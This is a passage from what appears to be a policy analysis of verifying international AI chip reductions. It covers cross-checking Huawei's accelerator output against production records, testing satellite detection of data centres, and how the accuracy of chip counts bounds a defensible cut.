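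Huawei's output would need a separate check against factory records. The auditor could compare the number of wafers started, the share of chips that passed their tests and the deliveries of fast memory. Each accelerator model needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so the deliveries limit how many accelerators Huawei could have finished. Huawei could exceed that limit if it had a stockpile of memory or a new Chinese supplier, but faking three consistent records would be much harder than faking one.

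A test of detection would be even cheaper. A government could list the data centres in one of its own provinces or states from utility and tax records, give satellite pictures of the area to several teams without the list, and score how well they find sites of each size. A few hundred sites between 0.5 and 20 MW would give far better evidence of where detection fails than the four that Clymer's classifier missed. The test would still give little evidence about sites that a state had disguised, unless the organisers disguised some themselves.

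The results would show how deep a cut the count could support. If the sealed estimates came within 1% of the audited figures, a party could hide enough chips to exceed its target by about 9% after a 90% cut, and many governments might accept that. If they came within 5%, a 50% cut would be defensible, but not a 90% cut. If they missed by a third, as the two estimates of Huawei's production suggest they might, the parties would do better to limit removals to campuses where inspectors can count the racks in person.
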